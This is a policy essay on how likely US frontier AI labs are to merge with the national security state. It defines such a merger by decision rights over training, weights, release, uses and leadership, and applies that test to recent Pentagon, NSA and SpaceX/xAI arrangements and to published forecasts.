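# Merger of frontier AI labs with national security states: how likely it is and who would be in control

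## Three possible futures for frontier AI labs

In a merger of frontier AI labs with a national security state, a government and the companies that build the most capable AI models share the main decisions about those models, whoever legally owns the companies. The United States has only a few such labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The national security state is a government's military, intelligence, nuclear and export-control bodies and the leaders who direct them. Some forecasters expect the labs and the state to merge as AI grows more powerful. Others expect the labs to remain private companies under ordinary law, and some people worry that a lab could grow strong enough to defy its own government.

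### What a frontier lab makes

A frontier lab makes general-purpose models, each of which can write software, answer questions, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on its own. In a training run, tens of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until it performs well. The weights are the most valuable thing the lab owns, and they are easy to copy and carry. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a disk that anyone can buy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove the restrictions its maker built in.

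Computing power, or "compute", means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. A lab needs compute to train models, run research experiments and serve users, and the amount available limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Large data centres are hard to copy or hide, unlike model weights, so a government that wants control over AI has good reason to start with the chips. Much of the compute belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which gives them some leverage. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay on state control in both countries, suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

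Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Once weights are published, nobody can take them back. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The leading American labs instead keep their best weights secret, so someone has to guard them and decide who may use them.

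A state that seized only a model's weights would not stay in control for long, though, because a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* makes this point about the labs' finances, but it applies to governments as well. To stay in control, a state would also need a say over the next training run, the chips and the staff. It therefore helps to think of control as a set of decision rights: the powers to start or stop training, hold the weights, approve release, set permitted uses, and appoint or remove leaders.

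### The US national security state

The president directs the agencies and can issue executive orders without waiting for Congress, though Congress writes the laws and appropriates the money. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) buys AI models for military work and wants to use them with as few conditions as possible.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the most important intelligence agency here because it both breaks into foreign networks and defends the government's own. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. It adds that Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

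The Department of Energy is a less obvious member of the group. It maintains the country's nuclear weapons and runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers, which makes it the usual civilian candidate to host a government AI project. In February 2025, its secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

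The Commerce Department has two important tools, though it looks like a trade ministry. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, including those on advanced chips. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models from labs that take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic joined first. A department web page then announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, but the page disappeared soon afterward. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* counts nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, as involving Commerce. The department's jobs include both promoting exports of American AI and identifying security risks.

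These bodies want different things, and they do not always have a settled way to decide among themselves. According to The Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies, labs and cloud companies seem to have "improvised a decision process in real time" when the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Saying that "the state" would take control of AI can leave unclear which part of the state would have that control.

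### Private development, merger or corporate independence

The US government officially favours private development under ordinary regulation. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) commits it to conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish". Under this arrangement, each company chooses what to train and when to sell it, within legal limits that apply to every company, and the government is one customer among many. Ordinary regulation can still be heavy. A drug maker, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, yet few people think of drug makers as arms of the state. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft House bill whose first title covers the governance of frontier AI, is an attempt at rules of this general kind.

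In a merger, the government gains a real say over decisions that the lab used to make alone, and the lab may get money, chips, protection or influence over policy in return. The owners need not change. The Cairo Review expects American labs to stay in private hands while they take on security clearances, classified work, mandatory reporting and a duty to put the government first in a crisis, much as defence contractors do. This growing control without ownership is called soft nationalization. The Review treats hard nationalization, in which the government takes ownership of a lab or takes over its models and staff, as an option for emergencies.

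Independent corporate power is the rival outcome, in which a lab can successfully refuse its home state on matters the state considers vital. The extreme version is a coup. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay did much to start this debate, thought it plausible that the head of a private lab with superintelligent AI (systems far smarter than people) would have "the power to literally coup the US government". Gibbons describes a milder form that already exists, in which chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic individually decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. This gives them great power over the public, but it is much weaker evidence that they have power against the state. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government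 caused two of the most capable American models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

Merger can be more likely than corporate independence without being likely overall, because continued private development under regulation is also possible. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked a panel of forecasters and policy experts whether a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The panel's average answer was 34%. If, purely for illustration, corporate independence has a 6% chance, private development under regulation gets the remaining 60%. Merger would then be more than five times as likely as corporate independence, but still less likely than regulated private development.

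The comparison is less clear than this arithmetic suggests. The panel counted an outcome as a merger only if the government both controlled the start and end of training and acquired the finished model. Close oversight of a private lab would not count, nor would buying a model after it was trained. Some of the remaining 66% therefore consists of arrangements that a looser definition would call a merger. A country could also see more than one outcome at once, with one lab doing extensive classified work while another sells mostly to businesses.

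Much of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will become, and how fast. If progress is slow, legislators have time to write rules and there is less reason to go beyond regulation. Even Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation might be appropriate in a slower world. Corporate independence and merger become serious possibilities when a model is so important that a government cannot accept a refusal from its owner. The argument that merger is more likely than independence mostly applies to a world with such models, and it is little help in judging whether they will exist.

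### How the idea arose

Governments had begun to intervene in the labs before the idea of a merger became popular. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise national defence orders and demand information from companies. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results. This gave officials some insight into the labs' work but no control over it.

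The chapter *IV. The Project* in Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner argued that no startup could secure or command a technology so decisive in war. Labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not need to seize the labs by force. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's).

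Aschenbrenner repeatedly presented this as a prediction, but he also called the project the only sane option in the same chapter, so his forecast is hard to separate from his advocacy. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Anyone who doubts that AGI will come so soon has little reason to expect a government project on Aschenbrenner's schedule, though slower progress could still lead to one.

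The idea reached Congress within six months. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. On 19 November 2024, the advisory commission sent Congress its annual report, which all 12 members had voted to approve. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

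The commission proposed that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the executive branch broad authority to sign them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the top priority in the system that moves defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. When chips or electrical equipment are in short supply, such a rating could determine which companies can build first.

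The proposed "Manhattan Project" was a plan to pay and supply private companies. The recommendation named no agency to run the programme and left open who would hold the weights or decide on release. Digital Watch noted in *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* that the report also lacked a specific funding plan. The report is better evidence that the wartime comparison had become respectable in Washington than that a merger was under way. Eight months later, the Action Plan put private companies in the lead.

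By 2026 the argument had moved from forecasts to live disputes. The Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and the government tested its power over model releases in the Fable 5 affair. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that, during the Pentagon dispute, Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

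In June, President Trump welcomed the prospect of government stakes in AI companies, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a public fund holding half of the largest firms' stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". The debate was continuing at the end of October, when Ackerman (2026) argued for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

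People who now favour state control want it for quite different reasons. Aschenbrenner was concerned about espionage and war, while Sanders wants the public to share in the profits and have seats on company boards. A policy that satisfies one of them could give the other nothing he wants, because a government can own shares in a lab without directing its training runs, or the reverse.

The wartime comparison may also help bring about what it describes. The Cairo Review warns that when American lab leaders liken their products to nuclear weapons, Beijing may take this as a sign of US government intent, and each government may then draw its own labs closer. Anderson-Samways and Delaney similarly worry that overconfident forecasts of a government project could lead other countries to start their own.

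### The open questions

At what point does a contract or a safety rule become a merger? Are the reasons for expecting a merger consistent with structured forecasts and the history of earlier technologies? How much control over use, release and ownership had moved to the government in the United States by December 2026, and how does that compare with the United Arab Emirates, where a ruling family backs the leading AI company, and China, where the state has long steered private firms? If a merger happens, who would be in command: the president, the generals, a civilian agency, or the lab leaders who understand the systems? Would it concentrate power more than private development would, and which courts, legislators, inspectors or technical safeguards could still stop an order that should not be obeyed?

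## What counts as a merger of lab and state

Every leading American lab already has some tie to the government, so the term "merger" is useful only if it excludes most of these ties. A lab can sell a chatbot to the army, submit a model to the Commerce Department for safety tests and lend engineers to an intelligence agency while its executives still make all the important decisions. Asking who makes particular decisions is more informative than asking whether a lab has government ties or who owns it.

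### The decisions that matter

The power to start or stop training determines which models get built. An official who can only halt a training run has a veto, while one who can order a run also chooses what tens of thousands of scarce chips are used for.

Custody of the weights also varies in degree. A copy on a government server may still be under the lab's licence and technical control, or the government may be free to retrain it. Approval of release covers who outside the lab gets the model and when, and permitted uses cover what they may do with it. The power to appoint or remove leaders matters because a chief executive who owes the job to a government official may follow that official's wishes on other matters without formal orders.

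It also matters whether the lab can end the arrangement. A lab that lets the military set the terms of use for two years, and can then decline to renew, has sold a service. If the lab cannot decline, the government has taken over the decision whether to renew, even if the contract looks the same.

A lab and a state have merged when three conditions hold. The government has a binding say in the lab's training, release or leadership decisions. It also has power of its own over the lab's models, through custody of the weights or control of permitted uses. Finally, the lab cannot undo this arrangement simply by leaving a contract. This definition excludes regulators, however strict, that can forbid things but get no use of the model, and customers that can use the model but have no say over the lab.

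### Three published definitions

Anderson-Samways and Delaney wanted a yes-or-no outcome that forecasters could put a probability on, so *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* uses its two-part test of control over training and acquisition of the finished model. They required both parts because AI can cause harm during development as well as after deployment.

A merger requires government officials to have formal authority to start and stop training, but they need not choose the training data or supervise the engineers. The government must also be free to deploy its own copy of the model as it sees fit, though the company may keep a copy and most of the government may never get access to the model.

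Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two hypothetical cases that do not qualify as mergers. In the "daily report" case, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can force the run to stop over safety or security failures but never does. The company deploys the model unhindered, and the case does not qualify because the government acquires nothing. In the "mandatory copy" case, the law requires any company that trains a model with certain characteristics, such as military importance, to share a copy with the government. Here the government gets the model but has no part in training and no authority over it. A combination of the two cases could qualify.

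That combination would look ordinary. The company would keep its owners, its chief executive, its customers and its own copy of the weights, but the president could stop its work and the military would have a model to use as it liked. This would also be a merger under the decision-rights test.

The two tests treat control over releases and leadership differently. Suppose a law lets officials approve every public release, choose half of a lab's board and use its models for any lawful military purpose, but leaves the lab to schedule its own training. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition excludes this arrangement, although the lab would have little independence left. Their definition suits a forecasting question, which needs a clear answer, but someone using it to judge how much control had shifted to the state could considerably underestimate it.

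Cheng and Katzke (2024) describe a gradual process of soft nationalization and set no threshold. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, including monitoring, security rules, limits on customers, control over key staff and the purchase of shares. They expect the US government to combine these levers as its worries grow. It would then control the uses of AI that matter to national security, while the companies would keep most commercial uses. They describe full ownership as a last resort.

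This account fits gradual change well, but it would be hard to prove wrong. Under it, a rule that makes labs report their safety tests and a government veto over who runs a lab both count as steps towards soft nationalization. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization "is already underway" in the United States. Someone could agree with that and still doubt that the government will ever direct a training run. If "merger" meant soft nationalization in this wide sense, the prediction that labs and the state will merge would already be true, and readers would learn little from it about who is in charge.

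In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson use "centralized" to describe the number of projects. They ask whether the West should combine its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Either step would need substantial government involvement, but they point out that a government can be heavily involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships without centralizing anything. For example, it could merge with three labs separately. It could also centralize without a merger by closing all but one project and leaving that one in private hands under strict regulation.

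In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader objected that if officials decide who can train which models, when and by what methods, the result is effectively centralization. A co-author disagreed, explaining that they used "centralized" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the large first stage of training, because they were worried about one project having sole control of an extremely powerful technology. The reader's objection also applies to the line between regulation and merger, since a sufficiently detailed rulebook can leave a company with very few choices. Regulation still differs from merger because even a very intrusive regulator does not get a model to use for its own purposes.

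Centralization could also cover just part of the industry's work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to the state of the art with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

### From procurement to nationalization

In ordinary procurement, the government buys something the lab would sell anyway and accepts or negotiates the terms. It gains no say in how the lab is run. Regulation can give the state much more influence over how models are trained and released, but it doesn't give the state a model of its own.

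The Cairo Review expects US involvement to deepen in stages. The government would first monitor the labs' work through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then require permission for some deployments. If that were not enough, it would move to "operational integration", which includes classified development work, priority access to chips and power, and government direction of computing capacity. A merger would most likely begin at this stage, because the state would start to use the models on its own terms as well as restrain them.

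A lab could also lose its independence without giving up any formal right, if one government customer provided most of its revenue. It could still refuse the government's requests, but might go out of business if it did. The labs were far from this point in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion, on top of $40 billion it had just raised from investors. If the Pentagon had paid OpenAI its full $200 million award within a single year, this would have been 2% of that revenue.

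In a government-led consortium, the government coordinates two or more labs in a single project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney include any mix of members, so one consortium could contain a state laboratory, a nationalized company and a private contractor. The consortium is a merger if the government has authority over the project and gets the resulting model. An agreement on safety standards among labs alone is not a merger.

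Private companies also manage some laboratories that the government owns. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons laboratory in California, but a private partner operates it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney classify it as a government lab because they require only that an agency own most of a lab or that officials make up most of its management or board. If a laboratory like this trained a frontier model, the contractor's employees would make the daily decisions, but the department would set the mission and own the model.

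In the workshop's version of hard nationalization, a project starts at a private company and finishes in a government lab. The government might absorb the whole company, take only the project team and its resources, or take only the weights of the unfinished model.

It can be difficult to tell a contract from compulsion. If a company signs willingly and the president later uses the Defense Production Act to give the work priority, Anderson-Samways and Delaney still treat the company as a contractor. They call it legal compulsion only when the government uses its legal powers to force the company to accept the contract. They also count a company that signs because of informal pressure as a contractor. This makes the categories easier to apply, but when a lab signs under threat, calling it a contractor does little to show whether it could have refused.

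### The test applied to real and hypothetical cases

| Case | What the government gains | What the lab or its operator keeps | Is it a merger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four frontier labs, 2025 | Prototypes for military work, some of them adapted to military data | Training, weights, release, leaders and the right to leave | No |
| Agreements with eight companies for classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" of models on those networks | Training, public release and leaders | No, though withdrawing a model may be hard |
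| Anthropic engineers at the NSA | Help with adapting and using a model | All formal decision rights | No |
| Lawrence Livermore as a customer for Claude | Access for its staff | All formal decision rights | No |
| A laboratory with Lawrence Livermore's structure that trains a frontier model | Authority over training, the weights, release and uses | Daily management | Yes |
| SpaceX after it absorbed xAI | The same use of models on classified networks | Training, public release and leaders | Not formally; unclear in practice |
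| Hypothetical "daily report" case | A veto over training | Weights, release, uses and leaders | No |
| Hypothetical "mandatory copy" case | Its own copy of the weights and free use of it | Training, release and leaders | No |
| Both hypothetical cases combined | A veto over training, plus its own copy | Its own copy, commercial release and leaders | Yes |

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI labs may pay out less than their headline values. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July, with a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four companies (CDAO, 2025). The office would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised every option, which Breaking Defense noted was not guaranteed.

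The Pentagon had legally committed far less money. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a public record of OpenAI's agreement, shows $1,999,998 committed at the time of the award, or 1% of the announced value. By the end of March 2026, the total was still about $2 million. An amendment had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded maximum value by one dollar. Anthropic's agreement started with the same amount committed, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*.

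Both were "other transaction agreements" for prototypes, which are contracts that avoid many of the usual procurement rules. Anthropic described its work as finding useful applications, building prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on defence data, and exchanging technical and performance information. It also stressed its "strict usage policies". The Pentagon therefore gained some influence over specialised versions of the models, but no authority over how the next frontier model was trained or released to the public. Anthropic still believed it could set limits on use.

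The War Department went further in May 2026, announcing in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and that it was not clear how the department would use the new tools. Several of the eight companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models. All eight signed as separate suppliers, so the agreements did not create a consortium.

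The important phrase in the announcement is "lawful operational use". If the law is the only limit on use, the company has given up the power to forbid particular lawful uses. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) places the deals after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over this power. But individual contracts can contain other limits. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reports that OpenAI had amended an earlier Pentagon agreement in March to prohibit domestic surveillance of US citizens, including surveillance based on some commercially acquired personal data. The government had gained more say over permitted uses, though how much varied by company.

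The Pentagon also promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", so that it could switch suppliers. The labs' freedom to stop supplying it became less certain a month later, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system on which American forces depend.

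Under the memorandum, a lab that objected to how the military was using its model might have to leave the system running, and might even need permission to update it. The lab could still decline to supply the next model, and the old one would fall behind within months. The memorandum therefore limits the lab's ability to withdraw, but it does not complete a merger, because it gives the Pentagon no authority over the lab's training, public releases or leadership.

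Anthropic's work with the NSA is harder to interpret because engineers, as well as software, went into the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) put their number at about half a dozen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, they were there to adapt Mythos and support its use, and it was unclear whether they took part in live operations. Such close cooperation can give an agency knowledge it would otherwise lack and may make both sides reluctant to end the relationship. But lending engineers to an agency does not give it the company's right to decide what to train or release.

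Different parts of the government also had different aims. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the administration restricted its export, two people told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). One of them said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. The NSA therefore could not use the newest model freely, whatever copies it held.

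An export restriction alone is regulation and engineering support alone is a service, but together they come closer to a merger. One part of the government restricted the distribution of Anthropic's models while another used them for intelligence work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count the president, Congress and any combination of federal agencies as a single government, which is a good reason to add such powers together. But a restriction imposed once, in a hurry, is weaker than a standing right to approve releases, and Anthropic could in principle have withdrawn its engineers. The test is inconclusive when the government gets its powers through a series of separate actions and nobody has established whether it can keep them.

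Lawrence Livermore appears twice in the table because it is both a customer of an AI company and a government-owned laboratory. Anthropic said in 2025 that the laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff, for work that includes nuclear deterrence. That made it a large customer in a very sensitive field, but it had no more authority over Anthropic than any other customer did. The government owns the laboratory, but to control frontier AI through it, the government would also need chips, staff and a frontier training run.

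SpaceX is the hardest case. xAI won a Pentagon award in July 2025, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. The Pentagon later made a separate deal to run xAI's Grok chatbot on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and by May SpaceX was the signatory.

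SpaceX's takeover of xAI combined two of Elon Musk's companies and gave the government no new decision right, but it put a frontier lab inside a company that launches military and intelligence satellites. A quarrel over AI could now endanger rocket contracts, so refusing the Pentagon may put much more revenue at risk than xAI itself earns from the military. But the military cannot easily replace SpaceX's rockets, so it might tolerate a refusal from SpaceX that it would punish if it came from a company selling only software. Neither effect appears in a list of formal rights, and it would probably take a serious disagreement to find out which is stronger.

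## The argument that merger is likelier than corporate independence

A government usually wins a serious dispute with a company on its own territory, because it has the police, the courts and the power to change the law. The prediction that labs and the state will merge applies this ordinary fact to an unusual industry. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for it in *Situational Awareness*. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, added evidence about security after their firm, Gladstone AI, had interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from 2025, traces how a president and a leading lab might draw together month by month. Put together, their reasoning has five premises:

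1. Frontier AI becomes decisive for national security.
2. The government recognises this before any lab is strong enough to refuse it.
3. The state has force, legal powers and control over essential inputs that no lab can match.
4. Labs gain more from the state's protection than from resisting it.
5. Ordinary regulation does not give the state what it wants.

These premises could support the weak conclusion that merger is more likely than independent corporate power, or the strong conclusion that merger is more likely than every alternative, including private development under regulation. Aschenbrenner drew the strong conclusion and called a government project inevitable.

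### Premise 1: AI becomes decisive for security

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s through, for example, superhuman hacking or drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. A lead of a few months might then decide a war. A former cyber intelligence operator told Harris and Harris that superintelligence would be "a weapon for all intents and purposes". These claims are predictions about future systems. The NSA's use of Mythos shows that models already matter for espionage, but not that they can decide wars.

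A powerful technology is decisive only if one side alone has it. In *AI 2027* a single American lab is well ahead of its domestic rivals, but *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) reworks the story with two competitors only a month behind, which seemed closer to the real industry at the start of 2026. The gap between countries was not large either. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months. If rivals stay this close, no single lab is indispensable, and the government has less reason to take control of one. But a lab that the government can easily replace is also poorly placed to defy it, so close competition makes corporate independence less likely too.

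*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this account of AI as a national security matter is "performative", meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it describes. Officials who believe that AI is a decisive weapon will treat it as one. This is a good reason to be careful about spreading the idea, but a weaker reason to doubt the prediction, because a mistaken belief could also lead a government to take over a lab.

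### Premise 2: The government notices in time

Aschenbrenner compared AI with Covid. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expected AI to cause a similar shock, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a lab, and conceded that the government's response would be late and clumsy.

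The history of the atomic bomb, which Aschenbrenner also used, shows how late the government could act. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. This delay was tolerable in one respect, because no private company was building a bomb in the meantime. An AI lab would continue to improve its models while officials decided what to do.

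Officials may also know too little about what the labs have. American intelligence agencies are not free to spy on American companies, but China's are, so Harris and Harris thought the Chinese government might at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government did. Dozens of people in the labs and in government complained to them that company policy teams filtered what officials heard. Much of this comes from anonymous interviews, some heavily redacted, and outsiders cannot check it.

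Since then, officials have become much more attentive, as their intervention in model releases in June 2026 showed. A lab could still surprise the government by building a far better model and using it only for its own research. In *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain withholds its best model from the public but tells officials about it, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them" and might find out anyway. A lab more confident that it could keep the secret might not tell them.

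### Premise 3: The state has force, law and inputs

A lab can't hide its data centres or move them quickly, and it needs electricity, building permits and a steady supply of chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of computing power, so that nobody outside a government project had enough for a frontier training run. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this; Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways". jhallard assumes that a government determined enough would rewrite the rules, which is plausible if the president and Congress agree but much less so if one agency acts alone.

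The labs' foreign ties give them some room to resist a merger. Google's main AI lab, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced chips, so the US government does not directly control everything a lab needs. But a lab that left the United States would need another country to supply land, power and protection from American pressure, and it could easily end up merging with that country's government instead.

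The scale of private investment makes it harder for a government to buy the labs than to direct them. Harris and Harris cited an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. They doubted that the government could pay for a whole superintelligence project and suggested letting private investors share in the profits. A government could take control of existing privately funded data centres, but it would still need someone to fund new ones.

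A working research team is the hardest thing for a government to seize. In a scenario by jhallard, Anthropic agrees to give the Pentagon its latest model, but the model refuses some military work because of how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic will not remove the refusals, and after a legal fight the government compels it to retrain the model. The staff comply, but the job takes twice as long as usual. Within a month, three or four senior researchers leave, and the teams they led have to reorganise.

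Investors then worry about political risk, and the lab struggles to raise the money for chips it has already agreed to buy. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, reporting requirements and more classified work. The classified work divides the staff into people with security clearances and people without. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

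This is a thought experiment, but Meta's experience supports part of it. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the best labs. Many important researchers are already rich, so a government could not keep them with money alone, and in California they can leave for a competitor at any time.

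The threat to quit would carry less weight if the government controlled all the leading labs, because staff would have no independent domestic competitor to join. It will also weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Insiders told Harris and Harris that AI had written up to half of their labs' code by February 2025. For now, though, force works much better for stopping a lab than for getting its next model, and a government that ruins a lab prevents corporate independence but doesn't achieve a useful merger.

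### Premise 4: Labs gain more from cooperation

Labs need some kinds of protection that only a state can provide. When Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one operator described an attack that would cost less than $20,000, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. A company can add guards and barriers, but it cannot threaten to retaliate against the country that sent the attackers. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model weights, and OpenBrain's leaders later sign a contract that gives the government more control because they want to stay on good terms with the president.

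Money is another reason for labs and the government to cooperate. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders proposed his public fund. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a later version in which each leading AI company would give a US fund 5% of its equity. A government that owned part of OpenAI would benefit financially if the company succeeded, though a 5% stake alone would not give officials control over training or release.

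Lab leaders and their business partners have talked openly about nationalization, but their remarks are weak evidence that it will happen. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the US military. Wilkins reports that in March 2026 Karp warned of nationalization if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, and that Elon Musk replied "Good point". In June, Karp said he had been telling technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He was describing what would happen if companies ignored his advice to help the military and stop boasting about layoffs, which is advice that suits a defence contractor. His remarks are better evidence that job losses could create pressure for nationalization even if AI never became a decisive weapon.

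Altman's position is closer to partnership than to merger. He mused that a government AGI project might be better, but also called close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. When a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI, Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said no: "We control which models we deploy". OpenAI wanted the benefits of working with the state while keeping the right to make one of the main decisions.

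Some people inside the labs want more distance from the state. One hundred OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Anthropic had enough income to survive losing a defence contract. Lichtenberg puts its annualized revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026. A lab might also resist if it expected to become dominant. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three possible endgames, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that its rivals depend on.

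But the state does not need every lab to cooperate. If one capable lab is willing, the government can send it chips, power and contracts and leave the others to compete without them. jhallard points out that the government could also try to bring a willing but weaker lab up to the frontier. That would be slow and might fail, but the attempt would still take scarce resources away from labs that refused.

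### Premise 5: Regulation is not enough

Aschenbrenner argues against relying on regulation because AI systems may begin to improve AI research very quickly, and officials may then have to make decisions that no rulebook covers. In one of his examples, safety tests on a new model give ambiguous results just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A regulator that sets standards over several years would be badly suited to making that decision, and competing labs might be unable to agree on a delay.

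Even so, governments have left many militarily vital technologies in private hands. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives electricity, steel, explosives and computing as examples. Armies cannot fight without them, but the state is usually just a customer, and often not the largest. Adam Thierer observes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. Such calls are thus poor evidence that control will follow.

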